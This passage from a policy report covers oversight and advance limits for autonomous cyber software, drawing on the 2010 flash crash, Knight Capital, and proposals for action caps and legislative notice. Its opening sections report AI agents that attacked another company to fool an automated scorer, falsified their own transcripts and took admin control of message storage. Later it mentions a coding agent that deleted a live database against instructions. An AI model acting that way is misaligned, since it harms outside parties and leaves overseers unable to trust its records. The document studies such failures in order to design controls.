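The METR and Redwood researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked mainly from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and from about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. From these, the researchers could establish roughly how many agents took part, how the agents divided the work, and the order of the main events.

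They could also correct an early account of why the attack happened. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers that would let them pass the test. METR concluded that the attack had more to do with learning how the automated scorer worked, so that agents with impossible tasks could trick it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the answers they needed, but they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had got them. They attacked another company to try to get around this check, which OpenAI had never built, as far as METR could tell.

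Hugging Face's record of the attack could hardly have revealed this mistake. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events, but a list of events doesn't show what the software was trying to achieve, and the transcripts were better evidence of that.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action, so the researchers had to estimate these, checking their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The lack of exact times is a serious gap for a duty with a 48-hour deadline. Most transcripts also lacked some of the agent's activity, though METR estimated that its transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main message board. METR could not explain why so many agents stopped early on July 12.

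The agents had also experimented with falsifying their own records. METR estimated that more than 7 percent of the transcripts contained a false record of some command. All the cases it found were small tests and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones. It also could not rule out changes to the messages, because agents had gained administrator control of the system that stored them by July 19 and OpenAI did not copy the messages until July 20.

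The terms of access limited the inquiry further. OpenAI set the dates in scope, which excluded earlier incidents in training and the later intrusion into its own systems. It could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators had affected some judgement calls in the drafting. An inspector general would have more legal power to demand records, unless the Secretary of Defense blocked the review.

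The researchers began with about 285 transcripts selected by OpenAI. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them a much larger one for the third visit. On that visit they also learned that a recurring word in the messages, which they had taken for a phase of a project, was the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the work. The Decoder reported METR's view that a full investigation, including the causes in training and whether the planned fixes would work, could take weeks or months.

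### Are logs better than witnesses?

Autonomous software can leave investigators a fuller record than human officials do. In the Signal review, Defense Secretary Hegseth refused an interview, and the app had automatically deleted some of the messages. At OpenAI, reviewers could read what the agents had written while acting, and needed only the company's cooperation. Human officials rarely leave such detailed notes, and they have time to prepare a defence before an investigator arrives.

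Reviewers can also rerun software with different instructions to see whether it behaves better, which they can't do with a commander in a past crisis. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would break into systems outside its assignment. In early experiments, using the instructions and tools from one of its commercial products could cut the rate to less than 1 percent of the original.

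These advantages depend on someone being able to read the record. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks a capable person with enough time would have avoided most such errors, but no team of people could have read everything in the time available. METR also could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled it.

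The record must also be complete, unlike the FBI's count of its searches. Nayak and colleagues give their top auditing score only to systems whose operators log every action, keep the logs and let an outside body review them. None of the eleven past state operations they examined scored above 0.70 out of 1, although the scores are their own illustrative estimates from public reports. The Hugging Face attack suggests that the software should also have no means of changing the log.

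Investigators need to be more cautious with an agent's written reasoning than with its actions, because the reasoning may not reflect what produced the behaviour. Readers can also draw different conclusions from the same attack. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. METR found that some agents recognised the attack was outside their assignment and joined it anyway. Both descriptions may be accurate, since hundreds of agents took part, but a short notice to Congress that relied on only one would be misleading.

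A reviewer can treat the software's written reasoning as a hypothesis and test it by changing the conditions and running the software again. If agents attacked because their transcripts might be checked, telling them that no such check exists should make an attack less likely. Such a test requires the operator to keep the exact version that acted. OpenAI kept the main research model from the Hugging Face attack, but encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. These were sensible precautions against another attack, but they make such tests harder for outsiders to run.

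## Turning review findings into limits set in advance

Software has usually finished acting by the time a reviewer works out why it went wrong. But the operator can still turn the finding into a limit on what the software may do next, built into the software itself or into a separate program that controls it. The limit then works as fast as the software does, however long the review took. The FBI did something similar when it changed the default in its search systems. The best-documented examples come from stock markets, where trading software was already acting too fast for people to follow in 2010.

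### The crash of May 6, 2010

American share prices were falling on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, partly because of fears about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. an investment company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9 percent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

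High-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. The reselling raised trading volume, so the program sold faster. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45 p.m., these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, about 9 percent, and regained most of the sudden loss within about 20 minutes. Many firms had switched off their trading systems, so some shares briefly traded at a cent and others at $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

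A limit the Chicago futures exchange had set in advance stopped the fall in futures prices. At 2:45:28 p.m. its system automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds, without anyone having to understand the crash first. When trading resumed, buyers returned and prices steadied.

Staff of the two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published the official report on September 30, 147 days after the crash. In June, the SEC had already approved a first remedy, under which exchanges would pause trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10 percent within five minutes. But one mistaken trade could set off the pause, because the rule responded only to completed trades.

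In April 2013 exchanges began to introduce price bands, which prevent any trade outside a set range around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5 percent on either side for most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

The bands work whatever caused the price to move. The official report did not mention Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom American prosecutors charged in 2015 with market manipulation that they said had contributed to the crash. He later pleaded guilty. Reviewers can therefore miss part of the cause and still produce a useful limit, if the limit restricts the harm and not just the suspected culprit.

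Price bands can also cause trouble. On August 24, 2015, they triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds, and the pauses made some funds harder to price. Exchanges later changed how trading restarts after a pause.

### Knight Capital

In November 2010 the SEC also adopted a rule for brokers with direct access to an exchange. The rule requires them to have automatic controls that block an order before it reaches the exchange if the order would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or looks like an error.

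Knight Capital, one of the largest American share-trading firms, was subject to this rule when it installed new trading code in the summer of 2012. A technician forgot to copy the code to one of eight servers. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. On August 1, a setting that Knight had reused for the new code switched on the old function, which split a customer's order into small ones and sent them to the market. Years earlier, Knight had moved the counter used to detect when the order was complete, so the function kept sending orders.

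While handling 212 customer orders, the server sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes and made more than 4 million trades. Knight lost about $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

People had chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody treated them as alerts. After trading went wrong, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then began running the old function too, which increased the losses.

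On October 16, 2013, the SEC fined Knight $12 million, the agency's first penalty under the 2010 rule. It found that Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order, so someone had to watch the figures. The account accumulated positions worth more than $6 billion. At the average pace, it would have passed its limit in about a second.

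Knight had also lost about $7.5 million in October 2011, after a desk mistakenly traded on test data. According to the SEC, the firm fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send mistaken orders. The limit its review produced was too narrow to help the following August.

### What carries over to governments

Knight's $2 million limit failed because it depended on a person, so a government needs limits that stop its software automatically. The SEC could also punish Knight for lacking a control that the rule had described in advance. California's case against OpenAI may be harder to decide. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state sued on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, alleging that the company developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Whether safeguards were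 adequate is much more open to argument than whether a limit could block an order.

Other features of the stock market have no equivalent in state cyber operations. The SEC can impose the same price bands on every exchange, and therefore on every trader, but nobody can impose one limit on both U.S. Cyber Command and the Russian military. A pause that binds only the defender leaves the attacker free to continue.

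Exchanges also see every order and price. A military command knows what instructions its software sent, but it may not know how they affected a foreign network. It has no single number like a share price to show that something has gone wrong.

Exchanges can cancel trades, though they do so less often than one might expect. After Knight's losses, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six companies' shares. A command can unblock a server but may be unable to restore one it has wiped.

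A limit on state software therefore has to rely on things the operator can measure itself, such as how many acts the software performs, who owns the target systems, how long the effects last, and whether anyone has tested how to undo them.

### Limits written by the legislature

Deeks thinks legislatures should first decide whether they accept highly autonomous cyber tools. Those that do should define when and against which adversaries the military may use the tools, and what foreseeable effects they will tolerate. They should also require compliance with international law and "hard stops on escalation". She suggests a statute could require effects to be reversible, or allow only software whose decisions people can explain.

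She also cites proposals from others. The legal scholar Tim McFarland suggests that a cyber weapon might find targets by itself but need a person's approval before attacking them. The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, proposed limits on the force a system may use, separation between AI systems so that one cannot set off another, and several layers of authorisation.

Deciding early allows more people to take part. Deeks describes a dispute under the Obama administration over whether to warn countries that the United States was about to sabotage Islamic State services hosted on their territory. The dispute took weeks to resolve. Diplomats and lawyers could settle such a question once, before anyone switches the software on, so the operators would lose no time during an attack.

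Engineers could code some of her limits fairly directly, such as a list of permitted adversaries or a required confirmation. Section 1642 already contains such a list, which names Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. A limit on escalation is much harder to program because escalation depends partly on how a foreign government interprets an attack. Software could count the exchanges with one opponent in an hour and stop at ten, but the third exchange might already have started a crisis.

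Congress does not appear to have enacted limits of this kind. The Congressional Research Service's list of selected provisions in the fiscal 2026 defense act includes one that creates a Pentagon team to set standards for testing AI models, but none that limits what autonomous cyber software may do.

### Reversible actions and operating conditions

Two technical proposals from 2026 get closer to rules that a program can follow. Both were written mainly for organisations defending their own computers.

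*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes an "action envelope", the set of actions that software may take without approval. An accountable person sets the envelope in advance, and it may include only actions that can be reversed within a time the organisation can tolerate. People audit a sample of these actions afterwards. The software must wait for approval before taking any other action, and may not take it if there is no time to wait. Only people may change the envelope.

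How much freedom an action gets depends on how much harm a mistake would do, how quickly someone could undo it, whether a person has time to review it, whether something independent can check it, and whether an adversary could manipulate the information behind it. For example, software could block a suspicious source by itself if the block expires automatically, but it could disconnect a working machine only if staff had tested how to restore it.

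Ghanem recalls a 2025 incident in which an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database although its instructions forbade changes. The company behind the agent responded by automatically separating live data from development work and making changes easier to undo, so it no longer relied on the instruction alone.

The program that enforces a limit may share the faults of the software it controls, especially if both use similar AI models. Ghanem proposes a ratio to measure this:

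**ratio = share of the software's own faults that the checker misses ÷ share of independently planted faults that it misses**

Suppose a checker misses 10 percent of the faults that testers plant but 30 percent of those the software produces on its own. The ratio of the two miss rates is 3, so tests with planted faults understate the checker's miss rate for this software by a factor of three. A ratio of 1 would mean that it catches both kinds equally well. A simple counter that blocks the 201st action needs no AI model and avoids most of this problem.

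The paper reports no experiment, so it is still a hypothesis that, when there are many actions, auditing a sample catches more mistakes than approving every one. The claim is plausible because people who approve hundreds of requests stop reading them.

In *SecODD*, Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) borrow an idea from self-driving cars, whose makers specify the roads and conditions in which a car may drive itself. They define what the software may do as a set of allowed combinations of systems, times, data and actions. Their example is a company's security team.

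| Limit on | Software may act alone | Software may not act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Test machines and isolated accounts | Live access controls and customer services |
| Times | Supervised normal operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations and change freezes |
| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data and trade secrets |
| Actions | Watch, alert, slow traffic, isolate one machine | Cancel everyone's login credentials |

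One proposal would allow an autonomous action only if it stays within limits set in advance, a qualified person can interrupt it, staff can recover from it, and investigators can reconstruct it. Each condition has a test. For interruption, the operator uses its logs to estimate the probability that a qualified person could override the software in time. Operators must also be able to halt the software through at least two independent channels. For recovery, staff must rehearse undoing the action, and if a rehearsal fails or takes too long, the software loses its authority until they have tested it again. Incident reports go to an outside registry at 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

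Kang and colleagues work through two hypothetical failures. In one, staff are moving thousands of files as planned, but security software misidentifies the changing file names as ransomware encrypting the files and cuts off the server. In the other, clocks drift during maintenance, so employees' one-time login codes fail, and the software cancels credentials across the whole organisation.

Each proposed remedy turns a review finding into a limit. The remedy for the first failure would limit the software to giving advice whenever it lacked current information about planned changes. The remedy for the second would stop it from cancelling everyone's credentials by itself, though it could still slow down login attempts or ask for extra proof of identity.

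The framework also has an exception that attackers might exploit. A severe alert, combined with a recent check that the system can be trusted, may temporarily allow the software to isolate live systems that are normally off limits. An attacker who can fake the alert may be able to make the software cause damage by isolating those systems. The paper applies the framework only to these scenarios, and operators are expected to adjust its default thresholds.

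### Notice when the software is authorised

Someone outside the military also has to know the limits exist. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, propose that a government notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an offensive autonomous system that could affect civilian infrastructure. In the notice, the government would confirm that officials had established who was responsible and assessed proportionality, and would identify the intended targets and foreseeable side effects. To discourage empty paperwork, the body could question the technical reviewers in a closed session.

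The duty would begin earlier than the 48-hour notice under section 395, which follows an operation. But software authorised at noon might attack at one o'clock, so the notice could still arrive after the attack.

Malik and colleagues report that most legislatures could not review such a notice under current law. They compared six oversight bodies and found that laws granting access to secrets often exclude ongoing operations.

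| Oversight body | Right to classified material | Obstacle to reviewing a live military cyber operation |
|---|---|---|
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Yes | It and the prime minister must normally agree that the operation is over |
| US intelligence committees | Yes | They receive covert-action notices, but military operations go to other committees |
| India's Standing Committee on Defence | No | It has no right to operational briefings |
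| Germany's parliamentary control panel | The government must inform it but can refuse | Its remit does not include the armed forces' cyber units |
| France's parliamentary intelligence delegation | Yes | The law withholds current operations and the instructions for them |
| Australia's joint intelligence committee | Yes | The law excludes past, current and planned operations |

The British restriction is somewhat weaker than the paper suggests. The Justice and Security Act 2013 also lets the committee consider an operation if the prime minister asks it to or an agency volunteers the information. The government could therefore send the notice, but the committee could not require it to.

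Malik and colleagues prefer Canada's rule as a model. The Canadian committee can review an operation unless it is still running and the minister decides that a review would do harm. The minister must give reasons, and can no longer block the review once the operation ends. Malik and colleagues would add a duty to notify the committee when an operation is authorised, so that a record would exist even if the review came later.

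Their account of American law contains a significant mistake. They contrast the 48-hour notice of a raid with cyber reporting, which they describe as a single quarterly briefing. But the defense committees already receive 48-hour notices of particular military cyber operations under sections 395 and 396 of Title 10.

The criticism is still partly right after this correction. Congress may learn of operations outside sections 395 and 396 only in the quarterly briefing, and neither section requires notice when the Pentagon authorises an autonomous system. The closest existing requirement is the 15-day notice of a newly approved concept of operations. Congress could shorten that deadline to 72 hours for autonomous systems and require the notice to state the systems' limits.

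The proposal also excludes purely defensive tools, to avoid discouraging their use. But governments have the strongest reason to let software act without waiting for a person when it is used for defence. A program that defends a network by disabling the attacker's server could be classed as purely defensive or not, and the government that owes the notice would presumably decide.

### Directive 3000.09

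The Pentagon already requires some limits of this kind for physical weapons under Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which covers the design, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), such a weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator before continuing. If the system's operating state changes, for instance through machine learning, the Pentagon must test it again. Senior officials must approve a covered system before formal development and again before fielding.

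The directive doesn't apply to cyberspace capabilities, such as software that attacks a network. Even for physical weapons, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* criticised the lack of transparency around such waivers.

Congress has since created three reporting duties, which the Congressional Research Service lists:

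- The Secretary must notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive and explain why.
- Each year until the end of 2029, he must report to them on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
- Under the fiscal 2026 defense act, Congress must also receive notice of any waiver.

Under these duties, Congress learns about the rules and the weapons, which may help it object before an attack. Extending the duties to autonomous cyber software would be a modest change.

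The January 2023 version of the directive was still the latest in March 2026 and was probably still in force in December. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the directive's definitions needed an update. The House's draft defense bill would require a new version. On September 30, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered preparations for a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. His order gives the Pentagon another reason to revisit the directive.

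### A cap on actions

Notice and review could also become conditions that the software needs to keep running. Suppose Cyber Command uses software to defend Pentagon networks. Inside those networks it can block traffic without a cap. It can also disable an attacking server elsewhere, within these limits:

- It may disable at most 200 servers in each 24-hour period.
- Each server starts working again after six hours.
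- It may not touch systems on a protected list, which includes hospitals and power grids.
- It must stop acting outside Pentagon networks 48 hours after its first such act unless the defense committees have confirmed that they received a notice.
- It must stop after 30 days unless an inspector general has completed a review.

The committees confirm only that they received the notice, which does not amount to approval. A separate program counts the acts and checks the deadlines, and the software that performs the acts cannot access it.

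An attack begins at 3 a.m. on a Monday. The software disables 140 servers in the first 24 hours and reaches its cap of 200 at 7 p.m. on Tuesday. For the next eight hours it can only recommend targets to an officer. At 3 a.m. on Wednesday it stops acting outside the Pentagon's networks because the department's lawyers are still arguing about the wording of the notice and have not sent it. The lawyers send it at 9 a.m., a committee clerk confirms receipt, and the software resumes.

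The inspector general later finds that 31 of the first 340 servers belonged to a university whose computers the attackers had taken over. The Secretary accepts a recommendation that a person confirm any act against a university. The review takes weeks, but the new limit applies from the next act.

Without a notice, the software could disable at most 400 servers. With a notice but no review, it could disable 6,000 in 30 days. Without a cap, software acting once a second could act about 2.6 million times in that period. The deadline for review matters because if the software could keep running during a review as slow as the Signal inquiry, which took 251 days, it could act about 50,000 times even with the cap.

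The suspension also supplies the penalty that section 395 lacks. An official who sends a notice late loses access to the software, and a Secretary who blocks the inspector general's review loses access to the software after 30 days. But an inspector general would face strong pressure to finish on time and find nothing serious.

No military command is publicly known to have tried such a cap, and the numbers here are illustrative. The cap is also probably more permissive than Ghanem would accept, since Ghanem's framework requires a person's approval to test an attack on each live target.

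### Where the cap could fail

An attacker could rent 200 cheap servers, use them as decoys until the software reached its cap, and then begin the real attack. Reserving part of the daily allowance for targets an officer chooses would help, as would separate caps for different kinds of attack. Attackers could still exhaust any cap low enough to matter, but the cap also limits the damage if they trick the software into attacking innocent people's computers, which is a good reason to accept some of the risk.

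A suspension could also come in the middle of an attack, as it did at 3 a.m. on Wednesday. The software could still defend the Pentagon's own networks, but that might not be enough. The rule could let a named official extend the permission for 12 hours, with immediate notice to Congress. The deadline would have little effect if officials extended it every week, so each extension should require a separate signature and be recorded as a late notice.

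Limits can also miss situations that nobody foresaw. The university was not on the protected list, and a future target might be something that nobody writing the list had heard of. Requiring a person to confirm any unfamiliar kind of target would catch more of these cases but slow the defence. A cap on the number of acts would count a single command that cancels 50,000 people's credentials as one, so the cap should count the people or machines affected. The separate program must also correctly identify what counts as an act. The NSA and the FBI both had software that searched data in ways their staff did not count as searches.

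Secrecy makes all of this harder to judge. Stock exchanges publish their price bands, but if the Pentagon published a cap of 200, attackers would know how many decoys to rent. The Pentagon could keep the numbers secret and still publish how often the software was suspended and how often an official extended its permission. The committees would need to see the numbers themselves and hear of any change. Members of Congress waited more than 17 months to read NSPM-13, so a law that creates such a cap should also require the Pentagon to disclose it to them.
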